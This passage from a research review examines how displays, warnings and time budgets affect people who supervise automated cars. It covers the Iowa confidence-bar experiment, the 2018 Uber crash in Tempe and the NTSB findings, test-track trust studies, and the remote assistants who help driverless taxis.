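Seppelt and Lee also used a statistical method to sort all 163 interventions into eight groups, according to how close the cars were, how fast they were going and how hard the driver braked. These are the most revealing results:

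| Interventions | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive, mostly in traffic | 9 | 2 |
| With about 1.4 seconds to collision, mostly in traffic | 18 | 17 |
| All those classed as safe | 38 of 87 | 27 of 76 |

The difference in proactive interventions was statistically significant, but it comes from only 11 interventions in one of eight groups. The difference in safe interventions could easily be due to chance. The display seems to have added some early interventions without reducing the number of very late ones.

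The display does not seem to have made drivers switch off the cruise control needlessly. When the cruise control was working normally, drivers kept it on about two-thirds of the time, with no significant difference between those with the display and those without. If the display had simply made drivers nervous, they would probably have used the cruise control less.

In rain, the display made no significant difference. Drivers tended to switch off the cruise control when it rained, so they experienced few failures. The display also relied on the radar, so the shape froze when the radar stopped detecting the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee think the fading colour made the freezing harder to notice.

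To measure mental effort, the experimenters had drivers listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions about them. In rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average and those without it in 4.1 seconds, with about the same accuracy. The difference in traffic was similar but fell just short of significance. The display did not seem to add to drivers' mental workload and may have reduced it. But the questions required only listening and speaking, so they could not measure how much time drivers spent looking at the screen.

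The 2006 experiment, which Nissan helped to fund, compared the display with no display, so it could not show that continuous feedback works better than warnings. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, made that comparison in two simulator experiments with 48 drivers. In the first, drivers who had continuous information about how close the cruise control was to its limits understood the system better, relied on it more appropriately and responded proactively to failures more often than drivers who had discrete warnings.

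*Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (Seppelt, 2009) describes reliance as inappropriate when a person uses automation that performs poorly or doesn't use automation that would perform better than they would. More appropriate reliance is therefore stronger evidence that a display helps than more frequent intervention is, because drivers who took over at every opportunity would also intervene early more often.

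The second experiment compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of the two, and the combination worked best. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the visual and mental demands of continuous feedback depend on which senses it uses and how complex it is. Drivers can hear that something is changing while they watch the road, though a continuous sound may become annoying.

### A confidence bar and a chime

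Cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, who therefore has a reason to keep watching the road. More advanced automation also steers the car. Engineers call it partial automation if the driver must still watch the road. Under conditional automation, the driver may do something else until a takeover request comes, so the driver's monitoring is reactive by design.

Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, tested drivers supervising cruise control and lane keeping at the University of Iowa. Sixty people aged 25 to 40 spent about 40 minutes in a simulator, mostly with the automation driving on a motorway at 65 mph. During automated driving, they answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. The researchers promised an extra $15 for a high score and later paid it to everyone.

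From time to time the car lost track of the lane markings and drifted towards the right shoulder. The researchers divided the drivers at random into three groups, which had different displays:

| Group | 5 seconds before the takeover request | At the request |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | No change in the green road symbol | Red steering wheel symbol and a sound |
| Bar | The "confidence bar" shrank and turned yellow, and a lane line vanished from the symbol | The same warning, with the bar red and at its minimum |
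| Bar and chime | The same change, with a chime | The same as for the bar |

Every driver experienced six failures with a takeover request and two silent failures, which triggered no warning. Drivers with the bar also saw four false signals, in which the bar turned yellow for 5 seconds and then recovered without a failure. If a driver did not take control within 6 seconds of a request, the simulator steered the car back into its lane.

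After a request, drivers in both groups with the bar looked up from the tablet significantly sooner than those with only the warning. The chime made no significant difference to how soon they looked up, but drivers with the bar and chime took over significantly faster than either of the other groups. Gaspar and colleagues also describe the silent-bar group as quicker to take over than the warning-only group, but they report no significant difference between the two. They show the times in charts without stating averages, so it is hard to judge how many seconds the chime saved.

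Drivers with the bar didn't steer any sooner. Those with only the warning appeared to move the wheel soonest, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that these drivers grabbed the wheel by instinct, while the others were better prepared. They also suggest that whether drivers looked first at the instruments or the road may have affected how soon they steered.

Drivers took over before the request in only 25 of 360 announced failures. Even if all 25 cases came from the 40 drivers with the bar, those drivers would still have waited for the request about nine times in ten. The bar therefore did more to prepare drivers for the request than to make them intervene before it.

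Drivers who had only the warning reported trusting the automation more and feeling more comfortable using it. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the other drivers' lower trust may have been more accurate, since the system was imperfect. But the drivers with the bar had seen four false signals that the warning-only group had not, and these alone could have reduced their trust.

### Five seconds' notice, a chime and a button

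The Iowa experiment does not separate the effect of continuous feedback from the effect of an earlier signal. The warning-only group received the request when the car was already almost out of its lane, while the other two groups had a signal 5 seconds earlier. An alarm set to sound 5 seconds sooner might have helped just as much, but testing that would have required a fourth group with an early alarm and no bar.

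The bar was also not truly continuous, since it could only be full, partly full or at its minimum. Shull, Gaspar and colleagues call it "3-stage" feedback in *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, their journal article on the experiment. A driver could not watch the bar shrink gradually and judge how fast the situation was getting worse. It worked more like a graded alarm, with yellow for "possible failure" and red for "failure".

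The yellow stage was right six times out of ten, so a driver who took over every time would have intervened prematurely the other four times. That would do little harm on a quiet road, but in dense traffic, braking for no reason could surprise the driver behind. Gaspar and colleagues do not report how often drivers took over on the false signals, so the experiment shows only one side of the trade-off between late and premature intervention.

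The drivers with the bar and chime heard two sounds 5 seconds apart, so their faster takeovers may have come mainly from the first sound. Drivers absorbed in a quiz may miss a bar that changes colour, but they can hear a chime without looking up. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that the most effective takeover requests included a non-visual signal.

The measure of takeover time may explain why the chime made drivers take over sooner but not steer sooner. The simulator recorded a takeover when a driver steered, braked or pressed a button on the wheel, so a driver who pressed the button at once had a short takeover time even if they had not yet corrected the drift.

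In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) gave some drivers a takeover request 6 seconds before a failure, others a continuous display of the automation's reliability, and others neither. Drivers with either aid took over better than those with neither. In failures that drivers could anticipate from cues outside the car, those with the continuous display appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly than those with the request. This is better evidence for continuous feedback than the Iowa result, because the request also gave drivers several seconds' notice. The advantage seems to depend on drivers being able to connect the display with something outside the car.

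An early visual message alone does not guarantee a faster takeover. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with 54 drivers. One group saw a text telling them to take over, then heard a beep about 5 seconds later. The other group saw and heard the warning together, with specific instructions, such as to brake. The second group took over slightly faster at every level of automation, but none of the differences were significant. After one type of takeover, the first group also braked harder and varied their speed more. The warnings differed in both wording and timing, so it isn't clear which mattered.

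*Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) compared plain warning sounds with two more elaborate designs. One showed the system's status and warnings behind the steering wheel. The other used lights to direct the driver's attention outside the car and a vibrating seat to prompt action. The lights helped drivers detect hazards and understand the situation in some scenarios, but neither design improved interventions compared with the sounds. The researchers suspected that the lights and vibration together annoyed drivers. They concluded that supervision and intervention benefit from different features, so a display that helps drivers follow what is happening may not help them take over.

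### Failures that trigger no warning

In the silent failures in Iowa, the car drifted as far as in the announced ones, but the display did not change. Only one of the 60 drivers responded correctly and in time to both silent failures. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, drivers looked up after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane. In seven, they took control after the jerk, when the car no longer needed correcting.

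Drivers did not recognise how poorly they had done. On a questionnaire afterwards, they rated how likely they would have been to take over without a warning, from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely). The average rating was 3.88, close to the midpoint.

The confidence bar could not warn drivers of silent failures because it depended on the automation detecting its own failure. If the software wrongly registers the lane as detected, the bar will be full, which may encourage the driver to keep doing something else. The Iowa results do not show whether this happened, because Gaspar and colleagues did not compare the three groups' responses to silent failures.

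A display that shows what the car has detected could reveal such a failure, because the driver can compare it with the road. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 48 drivers in a simulator that showed information as if it were on the windscreen. One group saw coloured boxes around the people, vehicles and signs the car had detected. Another saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

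Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and no warning sounded. A driver with the boxes might notice that the pedestrian had none, and a driver with the green line might see that it ran straight through the pedestrian. These cues help only if the driver is watching the road, and some drivers have crashed even while watching it. A missing box is also probably harder to notice than a flashing one.

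Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than those with no overlay; the average rating was 5.2 out of 7. Adding the planned path to the boxes removed most of this gain, perhaps because there was more to look at. But the type of display made no significant difference to whether drivers took over successfully, which they did in 186 of the 218 events analysed. Conditions outside the car mattered more, with drivers taking over about 0.6 seconds earlier by day than at night, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first.

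The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the displays. The researchers calculated that, with 12 drivers per display, they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Drivers who reported greater awareness were more likely to succeed, and the researchers argue that the displays help indirectly by raising awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, and avoiding a pedestrian may itself lead a driver to give a higher rating.

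Showing the planned path raised drivers' trust scores by about 16 points compared with no overlay, and showing the path and boxes together raised them by about 21. Scores ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, so the added trust may have been misplaced, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a benefit. A driver who trusts the planned path may be slower to question it when it leads into a pedestrian.

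The success rate in this experiment was also much higher than in the silent failures in Iowa. One likely reason is that the drivers had practised on a silent failure, so they knew the car could miss a hazard without warning them. The Iowa drivers had practised only with takeover requests, and had a quiz to occupy them. Training drivers to expect silent failures might therefore help as much as a new display, although neither experiment tested this directly.

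### Why a quick takeover can be a poor one

In half of the announced failures in Iowa, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before the takeover request. The researchers expected the blank screen to make it easier for drivers to shift their attention to the road. Drivers did look up sooner, but they took over significantly later than when the quiz stayed on. Nobody had told them that the screen might go blank, and some looked confused or worried when it did. Drivers may still have been thinking about the tablet while looking at the road.

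A driver can also take over quickly without understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count this as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10% of its travel. A driver who swerves into the next lane without checking it might take one second and hit another car, yet still have a better takeover time than a driver who checks the mirrors first and takes three seconds.

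The time budget is how long the driver has to take over before the automation can no longer handle the situation. Studies in the review generally found that drivers with shorter budgets took over faster but drove worse afterwards and tended to overreact, for example by braking or steering too hard. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver was rushed.

Time pressure also affects what drivers decide. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers respond to an automated car's suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from each possible decision, then combined these ratings with the accuracy of the car's suggestions to calculate the best decision.

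For example, suppose that 80% of the car's suggestions to swerve are right. If people value a necessary swerve at +8 and an unnecessary one at −5, the expected value of following the suggestion is

0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 5.4

If the car is right only 30% of the time, the result is −1.1, so following the suggestion does more harm than good on average. A full comparison would also include the value of staying in the lane.

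In two simulator studies with 54 people each, drivers with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best choices, as judged by people's own ratings. With less time, they tended to make the same cautious choice whatever the car suggested, such as always avoiding a possible collision. That is often sensible, since a collision is far worse than an unnecessary manoeuvre, but a driver who always swerves will sometimes do so when staying in the lane would have been safer. The 3.5-second threshold is specific to these tasks, and people's ratings may not match the actual risks.

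A time budget based on the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, perhaps because the people in those cars were watching the road more closely than people in simulators.

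Takeover times also vary within a study, as response times do among control-room crews. In one experiment cited in the review, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times followed a typical skewed (lognormal) curve, about 44% of these drivers would need more than 3.52 seconds. The time budget would have to be about 5.7 seconds to be long enough for 95% of them, and about 7.1 seconds for 99%. These figures cover only the time to the first deliberate input, not the braking or lane change that follows.

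Van den Beukel and colleagues cite a study by Gold and colleagues in which a warning 5 to 7 seconds ahead was enough for drivers to avoid a stationary object, even if they had not been watching the road. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which drivers followed another car at a gap of about 1.5 seconds. When the drivers unexpectedly had to avoid a broken-down vehicle, they failed almost half the time.

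In their review, Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who receives a request long before any danger is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They do not give a figure for the best budget, but propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a margin. If the prediction is too short, the slowest drivers will still run out of time.

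Recent experiments have begun to test how a car should adapt its takeover requests to the situation. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over while they were typing text or searching for items on a tablet. In a second study, with 29 people, the request appeared either on the windscreen or on a screen to the right of the wheel. They recommend giving drivers more time and using the windscreen when the surroundings are complex but there is no immediate hazard, and giving less time and using the screen by the wheel for hazards in simple surroundings.

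These studies measured reaction time as the time until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, which reflects readiness to take over more than control of the car. The researchers also recorded how well people drove afterwards, which is a better test of whether the extra warning time helped. Designers can give drivers a longer warning only when the car detects the problem far enough ahead. For example, a car can give 12 seconds' notice of roadworks marked on its map, but not of a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

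## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and drivers who watched but did not act

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it alerted the person supervising it only 0.2 seconds before.

The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automation, which was driving it along a test route. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator:

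| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changed it back to a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between the two | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
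| 1.5 | Changed this to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second pause | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator steered | Began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

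### Why the car recognised the danger so late

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed the object's type, it stopped using the earlier positions. That left it with a single position, which, like a current-value display, does not show direction or speed.

The software treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it therefore predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking into it.

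Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car made no sound when the pause began. Afterwards, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Alarm designers in process plants also use delays to reduce false alarms, but Uber's delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

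To prevent the crash, the software needed to recognise the danger sooner. Removing the pause would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. On a rough calculation, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking at once within that limit.

### What a better display could have done

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down there for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input for 19 minutes.

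The tablet was above the phone and showed the route and the car's movement. It did not show which objects the sensors had detected, how the software had classified them or where it expected them to go. Operators could also use the tablet to record unusual events. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person in the car had done this with a laptop.

If the tablet had silently shown the changing classifications, the operator would probably have missed them because she was looking below it. She might have noticed a flicker at the edge of her vision, but she would still have needed to look up and interpret it. Showing the predicted path could even have reassured an operator who was watching the tablet, because the prediction was wrong for about four seconds.

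A sound would have had a better chance of getting the operator to brake in time. At full braking, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. To stop in time, the operator therefore had to be braking fully about 1.1 seconds before the impact, which is roughly when she looked up. If the car had chimed when it changed the classification for the third time, about 3.8 seconds before the impact, she would have had at most 2.7 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. That is about the average takeover time in the meta-analysis of 520 cases, so many drivers would have been too slow to stop, though some of them would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

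The chime would also have to be rare enough for operators to take it seriously. The NTSB does not report how often the software changed its classifications in ordinary traffic. Designers could limit the chime to objects moving towards the car's path, but to identify those, the software would need the earlier positions it was discarding.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Visual Expert, a human factors website, criticises the police investigation for ignoring how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car. Even people who are watching the road may fail to act.

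Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a Swedish test track. Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another car, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. Drivers could then briefly see an obstacle, either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car, before the car ahead hid it again. A few seconds later, the car ahead swerved and revealed the obstacle about 3 seconds away.

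In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for an obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began to steer before the car braked.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers told these 76 drivers about the system's limits and reminded them to look at the road if they looked away for too long. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

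| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Look at the road | 5 of 16 |
| Half-hour class with videos | Look at the road | 7 of 30 |
| Half-hour class with videos | Look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Although the class had covered obstacles that the car could not detect, some drivers seem to have given more weight to half an hour of faultless driving.

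Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to act. One said they had been about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the high-trust drivers typically steered only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and about half of the 21 never steered.

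The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They were also Volvo employees on a closed track with two researchers in the car, and some said hitting the obstacle probably would not have been dangerous. The share who crashed may therefore be higher than on a real road. Still, inattention does not easily explain the difference in steering times, because both groups had noticed that something was happening.

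### Three causes of late action

The operator in Tempe acted late because she was not looking at the road. A sound or a camera that detects when a driver looks away can help with this. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down seven times for at least 3 seconds each. A camera set to chime after 3 seconds could have prompted her to put her phone away long before the pedestrian appeared, and the chime would not have depended on the software recognising the pedestrian.

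A supervisor can also look towards a hazard without noticing that anything has changed. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track said they had not noticed the obstacle before the car ahead swerved, although their eyes were on the road when it first came into view. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed also appeared to show surprise later than those who did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. A display can help by making the change stand out, as a Trendicon does for a worsening reading, but only if the automation detects the change. The car on the test track did not detect the obstacle.

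Finally, a supervisor may see the hazard but trust the automation to deal with it. Making the hazard more conspicuous does little to help. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise about 2 seconds sooner when the obstacle was the model car than when it was the smaller bag, but they did not steer significantly sooner, and eight of 30 drivers crashed in each case.

To address misplaced trust, a display has to show what the automation will do, or that it will do nothing. A takeover request does this plainly. When researchers later staged the same hazard with a more automated car that issued a takeover request beforehand, nobody crashed. The Tempe software had enough information to signal uncertainty several seconds before the crash. The test-track car, like the Iowa car in a silent failure, had nothing to display, so the driver had to know that the lack of a warning did not mean the road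 was clear.

The three causes can also occur together. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of the test-track drivers. Crashes were more likely among those who had looked at the road less, stared fixedly ahead, or responded slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, though it needs testing on other people. A car could use such an algorithm to recognise a disengaged driver before any hazard appears, then reduce its assistance or switch itself off to make the driver take a more active part. That may work better than another message, because drivers had already come to trust the car after smooth driving, despite explicit instructions.

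### What Uber changed and what investigators recommended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and again put two people in each car. A new camera system chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also had cameras facing its operators before the crash, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

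Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second pause, let the braking force build up four times as fast, and had the car brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision. It also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but a car has more time to check a hazard at 25 mph than at 45 mph.

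Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber kept both features on. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its automatic braking alone would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre found in a track test that the same model could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down considerably before hitting it. Automatic braking helps with all three causes of late action because it does not rely on the supervisor to respond.

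The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, failing to supervise its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety assessments, and check whether those assessments include adequate monitoring of operators' attention. It asked Arizona to approve companies' safety plans before allowing tests, and the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of the six recommendations specified what the operator's display should show.

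## Remote supervisors of driverless taxis

The supervisor of Uber's test car in Tempe sat behind the wheel, but driverless taxis get help from people in offices that may be thousands of miles away. In February 2026, Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 70 of these people on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 in October, but Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staff count.

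### Help on request

Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Six said their remote staff only give advice. When the software meets a situation it cannot interpret, it sends a request, and a staff member looks through the vehicle's cameras and suggests what to do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example and compares its staff to dispatchers advising human drivers. The software keeps control of the vehicle and can reject the advice.

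After answering a request from one car, a Waymo agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says in its letter that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. This team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had done so only in training.

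Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely as a last resort, according to the company's letter. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* cites the news site Electrek's count from federal crash reports. Remote operators hit a parked car at 0.4 mph, a rubbish container at 1 mph, a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barrier at 9 mph and a tree stump. In at least some of these cases the car was already stuck or in a tight space, so leaving it alone would also have caused problems.

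### Problems that trigger no request

Remote assistants do not look at a car until it sends a request, which works as an alarm. Their monitoring is therefore reactive by design, much like the management by exception that aviation planners once proposed for air traffic controllers. Waymo says it does not expect its agents to watch cars and work out when to intervene.

An agent who looked at each of 43 cars for 2 seconds would need 86 seconds to check them all, and most road hazards develop faster than that. The agents therefore can't be a safeguard against collisions, and the companies don't present them as one. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the motorway.

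But a car can send a request for help only if its software detects a problem. The software in Tempe detected the danger too late for a request to have helped. Less dangerous errors can also go unnoticed. If the software misreads a temporary sign and the car enters a closed road, the assistant may not be alerted until the car reaches the barrier. Tesla lets passengers call for help, which covers some of these cases, but not when the car is empty.

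A request for remote help can also lead to the wrong intervention. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sensors can detect a cyclist, but when the software needs a person to interpret a scene, it may have no independent way to check the interpretation.

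### People who watched up to nine vehicles

The alternative is to have people watch the vehicles and decide for themselves when one needs help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested a display for this job on 24 people at Coventry University. Each participant supervised fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles on a single 50-inch screen, with 15 minutes for each fleet size.

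Every vehicle was a video of a drive around a simulated Coventry. The vehicles stopped from time to time, for about 20 seconds on average. Most stops were harmless, such as waiting at a red light or letting a passenger out. About once every 10 minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that the researchers had designed to prompt an intervention. For example, it might request help or stay where it was after the light had turned green. Participants could not drive the vehicles. If they thought one was stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary second operator.

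The display gave them four kinds of information about each vehicle:

| Feature | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Video | The view ahead |
| Timer | How long the vehicle had been stationary |
| Message | Why it had stopped, and whether it needed help |
| Green border | The vehicle was not stationary |
| Amber border | It had been stationary for 10 seconds, probably temporarily |
| Red border | It could not tell whether it would be able to move |

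Bogg and Birrell expected the amber border to help people notice vehicles that needed intervention. To test this, they switched it off for one vehicle's final stop in each 15-minute trial. Half of these stops required intervention.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people intervened more often when the amber alert was missing, both at stops that called for help (p = 0.004) and at stops that did not (p = 0.002). The alert had therefore prevented some unnecessary interventions, but also some needed ones.

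They explain this by people's discomfort with an unresolved situation and their preference for acting over waiting. An alert makes the vehicle seem aware of its situation, so people feel less pressure to act. A simpler explanation may lie in the instructions, which taught participants that amber meant a stop was probably temporary, so they had reason to wait when they saw it. When the border did not change, the timer passed 10 seconds while the colour apparently still indicated a moving vehicle. A supervisor might reasonably conclude that the software had failed and call for help. The experiment may therefore show how people react to a contradictory display rather than to the absence of an alert. The missing alert also always came at the end of a trial, when people might have been more inclined to act anyway.

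Other results do not depend on the missing alert. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (correlation 0.83). The messages mattered even more. People intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a request for help and 6% of the time when it did not.

More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took about 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress, and one said they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate. Some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or more messages. Unlike the timer alone, either would give a supervisor new evidence during the wait.

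### When holding back saves time

Leaving a vehicle alone 94% of the time can still result in many unnecessary interventions, because vehicles stop often. Suppose that 1,000 cars each stop 20 times an hour, and that people intervene unnecessarily in 6% of those stops. That makes 1,200 unnecessary interventions an hour. If each takes 30 seconds, they would fully occupy ten people with cars that were about to move anyway. A car that needed help would have to wait for one of them to finish.

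A display that prevents unnecessary interventions can speed up the necessary ones. Waiting usually does little harm when a car has already stopped. If a supervisor waits another 20 seconds before helping a car at the kerb, the passenger is delayed by that long, but the supervisor may learn that the car needs no help. The same delay could be disastrous for a car on a railway crossing, so a display should not encourage waiting in every situation.

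Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when it is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. But a supervisor watching nine vehicles may not notice that one message is missing. A vehicle that fails to detect a problem will also send the reassuring message, which is the one most likely to keep people from intervening when they should.

A timer showing how long a taxi has been stopped does not depend on the software understanding the scene. Designers could make it more informative by showing the usual length of such a stop beside it. If the usual length were 45 seconds, a supervisor would have a reason to wait at 40 seconds and to check on the taxi after 3 minutes.

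### What a remote operator needs to see, and when

Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts in remote operation what an operator's screen should show at each stage of helping a car. The researchers had examined more than 60 existing interfaces and sorted their contents into 57 kinds of information. The experts rated each kind as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Four of them rated the displays for staff who give advice, with these average results:

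| Information | While the car drives itself | As the operator takes over | While the operator helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Speed | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Map | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Car's predicted path | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Predicted collision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Signal delay | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Explanation of the car's behaviour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

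These experts saw little need for predictions while the car was driving itself. That makes sense if the operator always waits for a request, but an operator who has to decide whether to step in would need the predictions before any request. The low rating for explanations contrasts with the Coventry experiment, in which messages about why a vehicle had stopped strongly influenced people's decisions. The five experts who considered remote driving instead rated explanations at 1.4 as the operator takes over. With groups this small, one person's rating can change the average considerably.

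Wolf and colleagues then built two versions of a display and tested them online with 36 people, who guided a car about 50 metres down a street by clicking on photographs. One version always showed all the information, while the other hid some of it until the self-driving car needed help. The median task time was 62 seconds with the full display and 41 seconds with the adaptive one.

Practice probably explains much of that difference. Everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same scenario with the adaptive one. The two displays were also identical while people were guiding the car. Participants rated the adaptive display easier to use, but 12 of the 36 saw no difference. The experiment is better evidence for removing clutter than for any claim about faster intervention.

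### Four requests at the road works

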